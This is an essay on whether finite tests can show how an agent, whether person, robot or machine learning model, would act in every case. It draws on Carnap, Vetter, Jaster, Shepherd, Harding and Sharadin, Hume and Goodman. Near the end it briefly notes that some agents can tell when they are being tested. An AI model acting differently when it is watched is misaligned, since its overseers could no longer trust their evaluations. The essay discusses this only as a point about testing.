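# Knowing how an agent would act in every possible case

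## What it would take to know how an agent acts in every case

Someone who watches a person or a robot walk a few hundred times without falling will usually say that the walker can walk safely. That claim also covers stairs the walker has not climbed, wet floors it has not crossed and loads it has not carried, most of which it will never encounter. Philosophers call this sort of property a disposition. It consists in how a thing or an agent would behave under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. An ability is a disposition or something close to one. Because nobody can observe more than a small part of the behaviour in question, we can ask whether anyone can know that an agent has a given disposition or ability, and whether this difficulty counts against philosophical accounts that define such properties by how the agent fares across all possible cases.

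The textbook example of a disposition is fragility. A fragile glass would shatter if someone struck it. The striking is the stimulus condition, and the shattering is the manifestation, the behaviour that shows the disposition. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) says more generally that nothing an object actually does is necessary for it to have the dispositions it has.

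A glass may be tapped on the rim with a spoon or hit on the base with a hammer, and it may be warm or cold at the time. Each fully specific way of meeting the stimulus condition is a stimulus case. For the walker, a stimulus case is a particular walk on a particular surface with a particular load. It can be unclear what counts as the stimulus or the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for the glass, it is hard to say whether twisting belongs with striking, or whether splintering belongs with shattering. Similarly, it is unclear whether a stumble counts as a failure if the walker recovers or grabs a rail. Whoever runs the tests has to decide this beforehand, and the simplest choice is to take staying upright as the manifestation.

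A glass shatters when struck partly because of how its molecules hold together. Inner features that combine with a trigger, such as the blow, to produce an outcome are the causal basis of the disposition. The causal basis for walking includes muscles, joints and a sense of balance in a person, and motors, sensors and control software in a robot.

### Counting the cases

Suppose that ten factors affect whether the walker stays upright: slope, friction, load, light, wind, speed, footwear, tiredness, the width of the path and the number of other people on it. If each factor has only ten levels, there are 10 billion combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, testing them all would take about 19,000 years. A thousand tests would cover one ten-millionth of the combinations. An eleventh factor with ten levels would multiply the total by ten. Using ten levels is also a simplification, because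 slope and friction vary continuously, which makes the number of possible cases infinite.

Checking every case can be hard even for an agent made of a few lines of code, away from the messy physical world. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many different runs are possible for a common type of software agent, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Such an agent has goals, a library of plans for reaching each goal, and beliefs about which plans suit the current situation. An agent whose goal is to get home might have plans for taking the train, the bicycle or the bus. If the trains are late, the first plan fails and the agent tries another. A path is one complete run through the program, with a record of which actions the agent attempted and which failed.

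One of their examples has three layers of goals. Every goal has two plans, and every plan above the bottom layer requires two sub-goals. That makes 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions in all. If the agent never retries after a failure, the successful paths are easy to count:

- A goal in the bottom layer can succeed in 2 ways, one for each plan.
- A goal in the middle layer has two plans, each of which needs two bottom-layer goals, so it can succeed in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.
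- The top goal has two plans, each of which needs two middle-layer goals, so it can succeed in 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 ways.

If the agent tries its other plan whenever one fails, as agents of this type normally do, a bottom-layer goal can succeed in 4 ways, since either plan may work at once or after the other has failed. A middle-layer goal can succeed in 1,024 ways, and the top goal in 6,332,669,231,104. Roughly 18 trillion more paths end in failure. At a thousand tests a second, testing every path would take nearly 800 years. Another of their examples has 363 actions and more than 10^107 paths, far too many for faster testing to help.

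Winikoff and Cranefield concede that real programs often have fewer branches than these. For an application with 57 goals that managed business processes at the carmaker Daimler, they calculated between 10^12 and 3 × 10^20 successful paths, depending on how many actions they assumed in each plan. Tens of thousands of tests would cover a tiny fraction of a percent of these paths, and they conclude that testing a whole system cannot provide assurance that it is correct. They think the same is true of people. An examiner can certify pilots or surgeons but cannot make sure that they will act properly in every situation, which is why airlines employ co-pilots.

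These totals depend on what counts as a separate case. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) returned to the 62-action program with a weaker requirement: the tests must take every branch at least once, but need not take every combination of branches. For this, 141 tests are enough. Similarly, ten well-chosen walks can cover every level of every factor for the walker, if the tester does not care how the levels combine. Winikoff describes the weaker requirement as a minimum, because what an agent does at a given point can depend on what has already happened to it. This is true of people too. Someone who crosses a wet floor easily in the morning may slip on it after an hour of carrying boxes. A count of paths can also be too low, because it ignores the particular values that the program handles, and a single path can stand for endlessly many different inputs.

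The number of failing cases also doesn't determine how often the agent will fail. In the program with 363 actions, failing paths outnumber successful ones by about five to two. Yet if each action has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the agent misses its top goal less than 1% of the time, because most of the failing paths involve many failed actions. A claim about "most cases" therefore requires a measure, which is a rule for how much each set of cases counts. Counting every path equally is only one such rule.

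### Some cases, most cases, every case, the next case

The statement that a walker can walk safely may mean that the walker would stay upright in at least one case, in most cases, in every case, or in the next case it meets.

A toddler who crosses the carpet once without falling has shown that there is at least one situation in which she can do so. Rudolf Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, set out the general point as a theorem: a statement that something holds in at least one instance follows from any one instance in which it holds. It is much harder to establish that the toddler would fall in every case, because no finite run of falls excludes a success in another case.

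One fall refutes the claim about every case (the universal claim), but no number of successes proves it. As Carnap observed of scientific laws, the instances are infinite in number and our observations are finite, so each success may add to our confidence, but some instances always remain. He thought universal claims differ from particular ones only in degree in this respect. Even "there is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies endless predictions about what further inspection would find, so nobody ever verifies it completely either. Whether a tester could try every case for the walker depends on how the cases are described. With ten levels for each factor, the list is finite, and the tester could finish it given enough time. But if slope and friction vary continuously, a tester who made one walk after another would leave cases out even with unlimited time.

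A single case can neither establish nor refute a claim about most cases. A walker who falls on black ice may still stay upright in 99% of all cases. Evidence for such a claim has to be a proportion, which requires a way of weighting the cases and a sample that reflects those weights.

Before discharging a patient, a hospital usually wants to know the fourth thing, whether she will manage her own stairs tonight. The universal claim would guarantee this, but the claim about most cases would not, since her stairs may be among the minority in which she falls. She also does not need to succeed in most cases to be safe tonight. A frail patient might fall in most of the 10 billion combinations, which include gales and steep wet slopes, and still be safe in a flat with level floors and good light. Evidence about the next case therefore has to include evidence about where that case will come from,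 which a tester can lack despite knowing a great deal about the walker.

### What makes the claim true, and how anyone could know it

The question of what makes it true that the walker has the disposition to stay upright is easily confused with the question of how anyone could find out. A claim can be true even if nobody can find out whether it is. For example, the number of leaves on a given tree last June was either odd or even, although nobody counted them and nobody can count them now. Similarly, one can hold that facts about all the untested walks make a claim about the walker true, while admitting that people have seen only the tested ones.

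Carnap deliberately tied the two questions together. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted every meaningful statement of science to be testable by observation, and he held that knowing what a sentence means is, in a way, knowing how one would find out whether it is true. Dispositions are awkward for this view. Anyone who hits a vase with a hammer can see that it has broken but, as Anthony points out in *Dispositions and modals*, does not observe that it was fragile. So Carnap looked for a way to introduce words such as "soluble" through a test and a result that people can observe.

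Carnap first tried a plain definition, on which a thing is soluble in water if, whenever someone puts it into water, it dissolves. This fails because in elementary logic an if-then statement (a material conditional) is true whenever its first half is false. Carnap gives the example of a wooden match that he burnt up completely the day before. Nobody ever put it into water and nobody ever will, so the statement "whenever it is in water, it dissolves" is true of it, and the definition wrongly makes the match soluble. By the same reasoning, Anthony finds that the dry computer on which he is typing would be soluble. Similarly, a person who never walks would count as a safe walker on every surface.

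Carnap therefore gave up on a full definition and proposed what he called a reduction sentence: if someone puts a thing into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This avoids the wrong result about the match by leaving its solubility undetermined, since "soluble" now has a meaning only for things that go into water. Carnap accepted that consequence, though many later philosophers did not. Adding a second test with its own result extends the word to more things, but the solubility of anything that undergoes neither test remains undetermined.

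Under this proposal, if the walker has never been on an icy ramp at night with a heavy load, she neither has nor lacks the disposition to stay upright there. The same is true of almost all the 10 billion combinations, so there would be nothing for a tester to be ignorant of. That seems to be the wrong way to remove the problem, and Carnap's own example suggests why. He knew that the burnt match was made of wood, so he was quite sure that it had not been soluble, even though nobody had tested it.

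Most later philosophers preferred a different kind of conditional. A thing is disposed to dissolve in water if it *would* dissolve if it *were* in water. This handles the match and the computer correctly, and it was the usual analysis for several decades. It fails because outside interference can make what a thing would do differ from what it is disposed to do. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call this kind of interference a mask. A fink changes the disposition itself at the moment of the test. For example, a device might make a dead electrical wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so the wire would carry current if touched although it is dead now.

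An agent's dispositions can be masked too. In a case that Anthony adapts from Michael Fara, a man regularly sleeps when he is tired, and only in his own bed. If he were tired today, he would not sleep, because of deafening construction work outside his flat, yet he has not lost the disposition. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis tried to repair the analysis by bringing in the disposition's causal basis. On his account, roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some inner property that, if the thing kept it, would combine with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. This deals with finks, because it sets aside the changes they make. It is less successful with masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout and still does not break.

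Even without interference, a single conditional doesn't adequately capture an ability like walking. "If she walked now, she would stay upright" concerns only the situation most like the present one, perhaps a dry office floor in daylight, and leaves out the ramp and the ice. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, are among those who find conditional analyses inadequate, and they propose looking instead at the proportion of stimulus cases in which the manifestation would occur. On their account, the 10 billion walks are part of what it means to say that someone can walk.

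## Accounts that define dispositions, abilities and control by possible cases

Manley and Wasserman turned to proportions because they thought that no single conditional, however carefully worded, could capture a disposition. Defenders of the conditional analysis had tried to deal with masks by describing the stimulus more precisely. On one such version, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped on Earth from exactly one metre, through air, onto a surface of a stated hardness. This description excludes packing material and other unusual conditions.

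But an object can behave atypically even under ordinary conditions. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, retells Manley and Wasserman's example of a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot, its Achilles' heel. The block withstands heavy forces, but a chain reaction breaks it if it lands on a particular corner at an exact angle and with an exact force. If the precise conditional happens to describe that drop, the sturdy block would count as fragile. An object can also have a reverse Achilles' heel. A crystal glass might survive one exact kind of drop and break in all the others, and it would still be fragile.

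Judging people's ability to walk by a single case can give the wrong answer. A healthy adult who stays upright almost everywhere might fall if she turned her head at the wrong moment on a seven-degree slope with a bag in her left hand. A toddler who falls almost everywhere might get through the same walk if its build and timing happened to suit it.

Dispositions also come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, and one person can be steadier on her feet than another, but a conditional such as "it would break if someone dropped it" is either true or false. It seems natural to think that the more fragile glass would break under more conditions, and Manley and Wasserman built their account on this thought. According to their formula, which Vetter quotes, N is disposed to M when C if and only if N would M in a "suitable proportion" of C-cases. Here N is the thing or agent, M is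 the manifestation, C is the stimulus condition, and C-cases are stimulus cases. The crystal glass is therefore fragile even though it survives in one case out of a great many, and the block is not fragile even though it breaks in one. The walker is disposed to stay upright when she walks if she would do so in a suitable proportion of possible walks.

Manley and Wasserman replaced "most" in an earlier version of the formula with "suitable proportion" because some dispositions show themselves in a minority of cases. Their example is Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening and would do so on about a third of evenings. Other dispositions have no particular stimulus. A talkative person talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so the relevant cases are all situations. Vetter points out that the required proportion therefore varies enormously. A typical fragile glass might break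 in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. If the cases include every situation, the glass is safe in a cupboard in most of them, and it might break in less than 1%. She complains that Manley and Wasserman do not say what the proportion must be suitable for. The same question arises for the walker. We might say that she tends to stumble when tired if she stumbles on one tired walk in twenty, but we would hardly say that she can walk safely if she falls on one walk in twenty.

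### How much a case includes

The formula also doesn't specify how detailed a stimulus case is. The example of the one-metre drop suggests that a case is a type of event, which could occur in many possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, including everything that ever happens. On the standard theory of conditionals, "the glass would break if someone dropped it like this" is true only if the glass breaks in *all* the closest worlds (those most similar to ours) in which someone drops it like that.

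Vetter describes an object for which this reading goes wrong. In every kind of drop, it has a 99% chance of breaking. But for every kind of drop there are also some close worlds in which it survives, so it is never true that it *would* break. The share of cases in which it would break is therefore zero, and by the formula it is not fragile at all. Such objects may be common. Vetter cites John Hawthorne's observation that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is always a tiny chance that the particles of a dropped plate will fly off sideways. Similarly, if small random variations in a walker's nerves and muscles gave her a 99% chance of staying upright on every kind of surface, the formula would imply that she has no disposition to stay upright on any of them.

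To fix this, Vetter makes the cases as specific as possible. Each case is a centred world, which is a whole world together with a particular object and a stretch of time. A world includes its entire history, so each case settles whether the object breaks. The object breaks in about 99% of these cases and therefore counts as fragile.

Manley and Wasserman had considered a smaller repair, which replaces "would" with "would probably". Vetter thinks this is worse than her own version on either of two readings of "probably". If it means that the object breaks in many of the worlds that belong to a given kind of drop, context has to set two thresholds, one for the share of kinds of drop and another for the share of worlds within each kind, whereas her version needs only one. If it means that the object has a high chance of breaking in each of those worlds, it no longer matters whether the object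 ever breaks, and we seem to have described a disposition to *have a high chance* of breaking. She grants that this does not refute the smaller repair and only puts the burden of proof on its defenders.

One could object that nobody can use facts about whole worlds to decide what to do. People handle a fragile vase with care because they know that many kinds of rough treatment would break it, not because they have compared complete histories of the universe. Vetter replies that if an object is fragile, it is usually also true that many kinds of rough treatment would break it. If objects with leftover chances are rare, anyone who knows that a vase is fragile can be reasonably confident that many ordinary kinds of drop would break it. If they are not rare, most of our everyday beliefs about what would happen are false anyway, and the problem is not specific to dispositions.

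Her version has many more cases. Two walks that match in slope, friction, load and every other factor that affects balance are still different cases if it is raining on the far side of the planet in one world but not in the other. Each of the 10 billion combinations from the earlier calculation therefore contains infinitely many cases.

### Abilities as success when the agent intends to act

The same idea applies to abilities, but the agent's intentions also matter, since someone who stays in bed all day because she likes it there has not failed to walk. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) therefore holds that an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the agent's modal success rate. The walker can cross a room safely if she does so in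 a large enough share of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

Jaster chose intentions over desires because a stronger desire can override a weaker one. If the walker would quite like to go out but would prefer to sleep, her staying in bed is no evidence against her ability. Jaster also chose intentions over trying, because many philosophers regard trying as an action. We would then have to explain the ability to try, presumably as success in a large share of the situations in which the agent tries to try, and so on without end.

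The relevant situations depend on which facts the speaker holds fixed. A physiotherapist who wants to know what the walker can do given her muscles and sense of balance holds those fixed and lets the surroundings vary. A night nurse who wants to know whether she can get to the bathroom with a drip attached and the lights off holds the drip and the darkness fixed as well. The walker can have the ability that interests the physiotherapist but lack the one that interests the nurse. Holding facts fixed also helps with patients who cannot form the intention at all. On a simple conditional analysis, a patient in a coma has the ability to raise her arm, because she would have to be awake to intend to raise it, and so would raise it if she intended to. If we hold the coma fixed, there are no situations in which she intends to raise her arm, and so no sufficient share of successes among them. Jaster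 therefore concludes that she lacks the ability.

How well the agent performs can matter as well as how often. Jaster offers a toy model in which the overall success rate is

SR = (m × R) + (n × A).

R is the share of situations in which the agent succeeds, A is the average quality of her performances on a scale from 0 to 1, and m and n are weights that depend on what the speaker cares about. Suppose one walker stays upright in 90% of situations but shuffles, with an average quality of 0.5, while another stays upright in 70% but moves well, with an average quality of 0.65. If m and n are both one half, the first walker scores 0.70 and the second 0.675. If only quality matters, the second scores higher. Jaster does not think that anyone actually makes this calculation, but she uses it to show that proportions can accommodate quality.

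A walker who slips and catches herself has no time to form an intention. For non-intentional abilities like this, Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger to which the behaviour counts as a successful response. Here the trigger is the slip, and the walker has the ability to recover her balance if she does so in a sufficient share of the relevant situations in which she slips.

Jaster also distinguishes the modal success rate from the agent's track record, which is the share of successes among the agent's actual attempts. A track record is good evidence about what happens in other possible situations, but the ability consists in the modal success rate. Two walkers with identical records could therefore differ in ability if they would fare differently on walks that neither has taken.

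### Failing before one has tried

An account that defines ability as success among the cases in which the agent intends or tries to act leaves out anything that stops her from intending or trying. Storrs-Fox (2023) argues in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* that this is a serious mistake. He is concerned with how liable an ability is to fail, which he calls its fallibility. The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a short putt that he was able to hole. A professional golfer would also be able to hole it, but her ability would be less fallible.

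Storrs-Fox uses the name "Modal Tie" for the view that an ability's fallibility is the share of failures among the realistic possible situations in which the agent tries. On this view, an agent who tries in no realistic possible situation is totally unable to do the thing. He treats Jaster's view as a variant that replaces trying with intending.

His objection starts from an example by Keith Lehrer. A person has a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, which look to her like blood. She would take one if she tried, but she cannot bring herself to try, so she cannot take one. Modal Tie handles this case correctly, since there are no realistic situations in which she tries. Storrs-Fox then introduces Emma, who has no aversion. Deciding and trying result from many small steps in the brain, any of which can go wrong, for example if she gets distracted. Emma has a small chance of an error that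 stops her from trying, but once she tries she always succeeds. Her ability to take a sugar ball is therefore slightly fallible, but Modal Tie counts it as infallible because she succeeds in every situation in which she tries. Storrs-Fox calls this the Graded Obstruction Problem.

In more realistic cases, errors can occur both before and after the attempt begins, and Modal Tie then understates the fallibility. Suppose a lapse keeps a walker from setting off in 5% of the situations in which she has every reason to go downstairs, and she fails to get down 10% of the time when she does try. She fails in 14.5% of those situations overall, but her fallibility under Modal Tie is 10%.

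Starting from an earlier step, such as trying to try, does not solve this, since that can go wrong too. Storrs-Fox also does not think we can just add a separate account of the ability to intend. Jaster tentatively suggests one, on which this ability is a matter of how often the agent forms the intention when she has overriding reason to. Storrs-Fox replies that someone might have overriding reason to eat his spinach and not intend to, simply because he dislikes spinach. Another person might form the intention easily on ordinary days but fail to form it when so much depended on it.

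I think the objection is sound for some claims about the walker and irrelevant to others. A lapse that leaves her standing at the top of the stairs is as bad as a fall if we want to know whether she can get out of the building in a fire. But it does not affect whether she will stay upright when she walks, because she has not walked. Either way, the objection is about which cases to count. Storrs-Fox keeps proportions in his own account, where he uses them to measure how lucky a particular success was.

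### Control over what one does

Control comes in degrees even more obviously than ability does. Shepherd's *The Contours of Control* begins with Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie did what he intended, but he had very little control over it. Shepherd shows this by keeping the intention the same and varying the circumstances slightly. The ball might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or Frankie's muscles might be a little more tired. He would miss in nearly all of these variations.

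On Shepherd's account, an agent's degree of control over carrying out an intention is her success rate across a "sufficiently large and well-selected set" of counterfactual circumstances in which she has that intention and tries to carry it out. This rate depends on how strictly success is defined. In his example, Bill throws darts at a bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it in 11, comes within an inch in 46 and within five inches in 82. Similarly, a walker who intends to follow a painted line across a room might keep exactly to the line in 40 circumstances out of 100, reach the other side without touching a wall in 90, and stay upright in 99.

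Shepherd counts a set of cases as "well-selected" if it gives an interesting measure of the agent's control. The set has to be large enough for the statistics to be robust, and whoever selects it has to decide in some principled way what the agent's own powers are, since tools enhance them and injuries diminish them. Different sets are useful for different purposes. A set that holds the surroundings constant and varies only the agent's thoughts, attention and tiredness measures what Shepherd calls narrow control, and one that varies the surroundings too measures wide control. Sets can also include fears and desires that get in the way, which gives a measure of "hot" control, or leave them out, which gives a measure of "cold" control. Shepherd's example is Nic, a basketball player who makes 91% of his free throws but keeps missing when a game depends on them, so his cold control is much better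 than his hot control.

The walker might therefore have excellent cold, narrow control on the dry floor of a clinic and poor hot, wide control on footbridges, because she is afraid of heights. Shepherd does not think there is a further figure for her total control over her walking. When people say that one darts player has "much more control" than another, he thinks they are speaking loosely, often with normal circumstances in mind.

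### Capabilities of machine learning models

Researchers who test machine learning models (programs that learn from data) also make claims about what the models can do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the philosophical accounts to such claims. Their main example is the large language model, the kind behind chatbots. They leave open whether these models are agents.

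Anyone who tests a capability has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. For addition, a task might be a pair of two-digit numbers, and success would be the right sum. The tester also has to set the background conditions, such as how to word the request and how to turn the model's calculations into text. These conditions can greatly affect the results, just as poor lighting can make an expert misjudge a vase.

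Harding and Sharadin think reliable success is not enough for an ability, because it can be a coincidence. For example, a user might tell a model to answer 57 to every question, then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would answer correctly without doing the addition. They therefore include a condition that serves as the counterpart of trying. On their account, a model is able to do something if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across the tasks: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing that thing, then the model succeeds at it.

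Harding and Sharadin suggest a simple test for whether a model's output is directed at a task. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not. If the model is adding, its answer to "what is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The tester discards outputs that fail and looks at how often the model succeeds in the rest. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour alone may not settle what an output is directed at, and that testers may sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings.

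A walking robot that only replays one recorded sequence of leg movements may stay upright on a level floor every time. To find out whether a robot is doing more than this, a tester could tilt the floor, which should change its steps, and repaint the floor, which should not. If tilting the floor doesn't change its steps, its success on the level floor is no better evidence that it can keep its balance than the answer 57 was evidence of an ability to add.

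Harding and Sharadin say that the level of reliability required depends on the capability. For example, a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be a concern. They also distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do where people will use it. In their example, Kevin has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries. He cannot detect forgeries in general, but he can do the job perfectly well for an auctioneer who shows him only those vases.

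### A share of infinitely many cases

All of these accounts rely on a rate or proportion. If there were finitely many cases and each counted once, we could in principle calculate the proportion by division. But as Jaster points out, even an irrelevant detail can make the number of cases infinite. When we ask whether someone can jump, given her muscles, the length of each of her hairs can vary continuously across situations. So there are infinitely many situations in which she intends to jump and infinitely many in which she jumps, and dividing infinity by infinity gives no answer.

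Suppose a walker may face any slope from 0 to 45 degrees and stays upright only on those up to 30. There are as many slopes between 0 and 30 degrees as between 0 and 45, because multiplying by two thirds pairs each slope in the larger range with exactly one in the smaller. The intuitive answer that she stays upright on two thirds of the slopes therefore depends on measuring the ranges in degrees rather than counting slopes, and there are other ways to measure them.

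A builder who thinks in angles will treat each degree as equal. A road engineer will think in gradients, which give the height gained for each metre forward, and treat each equal step in gradient as equal. A hiker might care about the height gained for each metre of path under her feet. The results differ:

| What counts equally | Full range | Range in which the walker falls | Share of failures |
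|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0 to 45 degrees | 30 to 45 degrees | 33% |
| Gradient | 0 to 1 | 0.577 to 1 | 42% |
| Height gained per metre of path | 0 to 0.707 | 0.5 to 0.707 | 29% |

The walker and the slopes are the same in every row. But if the ability to walk on slopes required success in 60% of cases, she would have it if we measured the share of cases by angle and lack it if we measured by gradient.

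The choice of measure can also change which of two walkers counts as more able. A robot built for climbing might topple on any slope below 16 degrees and cope with everything steeper. It fails in 36% of cases when slopes are measured by angle, which makes it slightly worse than the walker, but in only 29% when they are measured by gradient, which makes it much better. If one walker succeeds wherever the other does and in further cases too, no choice of measure can reverse the comparison. But many comparisons are not like that, and for these "more able" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure.

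The philosophers who use proportions know about this difficulty. Storrs-Fox agrees with others that one can make sense of proportions among infinitely many situations, and sets the matter aside. Jaster goes further and refers to a proposal John Bigelow made in 1976 to define probability. Bigelow proposed to measure how similar possible worlds are and treat more similar worlds as closer together. These distances make it possible to measure the size of the region that a set of worlds occupies, like an area on a map. The walker's success rate is then the size of the region in which she intends to walk and stays upright, divided by the size of the region in which she intends to walk.

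This shows that proportions among infinite sets can make mathematical sense, but not which proportion to use. To apply it to slopes, we must first choose whether to compare them by angle or by gradient. By angle, slopes of 10 and 20 degrees differ as much as slopes of 30 and 40 degrees, but by gradient the second difference is about 40% larger. Jaster accepts that finding the right measure of similarity for a given purpose is "far from trivial" and would take another book. She adds that other recent accounts of abilities and dispositions face the same problem, and that she would use probabilities instead if proportions of worlds turned out to make no sense. However, assigning a probability to each range of slopes is also a way of weighting them, and we would still have to say where the probabilities came from.

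Vetter's 99% object needs weights as well. For each kind of drop, the object breaks in some worlds and survives in others, and the number of worlds does not fix the proportion in which it breaks at 99%. Weighting the worlds by their chances does. This seems reasonable for worlds with the same kind of drop, but it does not determine how much weight one kind of drop should get relative to another, just as the walker's chance of staying upright on a 10-degree slope does not determine how much weight 10-degree slopes should get.

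Context can help determine which cases count and how much weight they get. Jaster thinks that it determines which situations are relevant and what share of successes is enough, and Shepherd thinks that our interests determine which sets of situations are worth looking at. Harding and Sharadin say that testers of models in use need to understand the distribution of tasks the model will be given. That distribution supplies weights. If 98% of the walker's outings are on slopes below five degrees, those slopes should get 98% of the weight when we ask how she will manage on her outings. The same weights are less suitable for asking how well she can walk, since her success rate would then fall if she moved to a hillier town, even if nothing about her changed.

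Context may also leave open which measure to use. Someone who asks whether the walker can manage slopes has usually not thought about whether to give equal weight to equal ranges of angle or to equal ranges of gradient, and may have no purpose that favours either. Neither Jaster nor Storrs-Fox provides a general rule for such cases. The walker's ability could then be indeterminate, or there could be a correct measure that nobody has identified.

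### What someone would have to know

None of these accounts makes knowing that an agent has an ordinary ability, such as walking, depend on knowing that she would succeed in every case. A walker with an Achilles' heel can still walk, so a tester need not find it or rule it out. Under Manley and Wasserman's formula, he needs to know that she would stay upright in a large enough share of walks for the purpose at hand, which requires some knowledge of how to weight the walks. He does not always need to choose one measure. If she fell only above 44 degrees, she would succeed in over 96% of walks by each of the three measures in the table, so a tester who required 90% could use any of them.

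On Vetter's version, the claim's truth depends on what happens in infinitely many complete worlds, none of which anyone could describe in full. But nobody would have to check them one by one. One would only need to know the walker's chance of staying upright on each kind of walk and how much each kind counts.

Jaster's account also requires knowledge of the walker's mind. If she sits down halfway across the room, an observer has to know whether she meant to sit down before he can count it as a failure. He also has to know which facts about her and her surroundings to hold fixed. If Storrs-Fox is right about Emma, a complete record of her attempts would omit the occasions when a lapse kept her from trying. To learn about those, someone would have to notice when she had reason to act and didn't.

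On Shepherd's account, the tester can specify a set of circumstances and find the success rate for that set. This may be much easier, particularly if the surroundings stay the same, but the result covers only those circumstances. If he learns how often the walker keeps to the line when she is calm and the floor is dry, he would need further evidence to know how often she would do so on a footbridge.

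On Harding and Sharadin's account, knowing that a model lacks a capability takes much more than knowing that it has one. To know that a model has a capability, a tester needs to find one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when its outputs are directed at the task. To know that the model lacks it, the tester has to know that no such set exists, even among ways of wording the request that nobody has thought of. If even a single success would matter, the tester also has to know that the model would fail at every task under every set of background conditions.

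## Arguments that no finite set of tests can settle the matter

On each of these accounts, a tester has to reason from the walks he has seen to walks he has not. Several philosophers have argued that no finite number of tests entitles him to do so. This can mean that he cannot be certain how the walker would fare on an untested walk, that he cannot know it, or that the tests don't even make it probable that she would stay upright. The second claim is stronger than the first if people can know things without being certain of them. An argument that he cannot be certain may therefore leave open whether he can know that she would stay upright, or at least whether the tests make it probable.

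### Hume on tested and untested cases

The oldest of these arguments comes from the 18th-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, separates truths that we can discover by thought alone, such as that three times five is half of thirty, from matters of fact. Whether the walker will stay upright tomorrow is a matter of fact. Suppose she has stayed upright on all 20 walks that a tester has watched. In her case, the dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* attributes to Hume runs as follows:

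1. Any argument from the 20 walks to an untested walk is either demonstrative, so that the premises guarantee the conclusion, or probable, so that it relies on experience.
2. No demonstrative argument is available, because there is no contradiction in her staying upright 20 times and then falling.
3. A probable argument assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. That is what it was supposed to show, so it is circular.
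4. Therefore no argument justifies the step from the 20 walks to an untested one.

Premise 2 is enough to rule out certainty, and few people dispute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* calls it a fact of logic that no valid argument goes from premises only about the past and present to a conclusion about the future. The more radical conclusion, that the 20 walks give no reason at all to expect another success, depends on premise 3. That conclusion would apply to the next walk alone as well as to all walks. Henderson's Stanford entry gives the example of bread. Because bread has nourished people so far, we expect the next piece to nourish us and believe that bread is nourishing in general. Hume's argument puts both beliefs in doubt.

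In the walker's case, tomorrow's walk will show whether the tester was right about it, but most of the 10 billion combinations will never occur, so nothing will ever correct his mistakes about them.

One reply to premise 3 is that every basic way of reasoning faces the same circularity, since we cannot defend deduction without using deduction. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) summarises another reply, from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. He argues that induction is the best policy available, not that it will succeed. Suppose several people predict the walker's falls, one from her record and another from horoscopes. A tester can rely on each predictor according to how well they have done so far. For some methods of this kind, the average gap between the tester's errors and those of the best predictor provably shrinks towards zero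 as the predictions continue. However, the tester has to learn the outcome of each prediction and keep going for a long time, so these methods are little help with walks that never happen, or with a patient who goes home tonight.

### A walker who is steady until June

Even if untested cases resemble tested ones, we have to say in what respect. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word, "grue". As Warren (2021) explains in *Counterfactuals and Grue*, something is grue if it is either observed and green or unobserved and blue, so every emerald people have observed is both green and grue. Yet we expect other emeralds to be green, not grue.

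To apply this to the walker, call a walk an "upfall" if it takes place before next June and she stays upright, or takes place later and she falls. All 20 walks were upfalls. The argument is then:

1. The 20 walks fit the claim that she always stays upright and the claim that all her walks are upfalls equally well.
2. These claims contradict each other about every walk from next June onwards.
3. Therefore, the fit between a claim and the tests cannot be what makes it reasonable to expect her to stay upright next June.

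Goodman argued that a word like "upfall" isn't suspect just because its definition mentions a date. A walk is a "fallup" if she falls before June or stays upright later. People who grew up with "upfall" and "fallup" would have to define "staying upright" as making an upfall before June or a fallup after it, so their definition of the ordinary term would mention a date.

According to Warren, a popular strategy appeals to what would have happened in different circumstances. If nobody had observed a certain green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. If the walker had taken yesterday's walk next July instead, she would have stayed upright, and the walk would not have been an upfall. But anyone who seriously suspects that she will start falling in June will deny that she would have stayed upright. We have good reason to think that looking at an emerald doesn't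 change its colour. Some agents can tell when someone is testing them, so we need separate evidence that testing doesn't change how they act.

Goodman's own answer was to prefer words with a history of use in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that philosophers have given this answer surprisingly little attention. Entrenchment describes our habits well, but asking why past success should make a word a good guide to new cases raises Hume's question about induction again.

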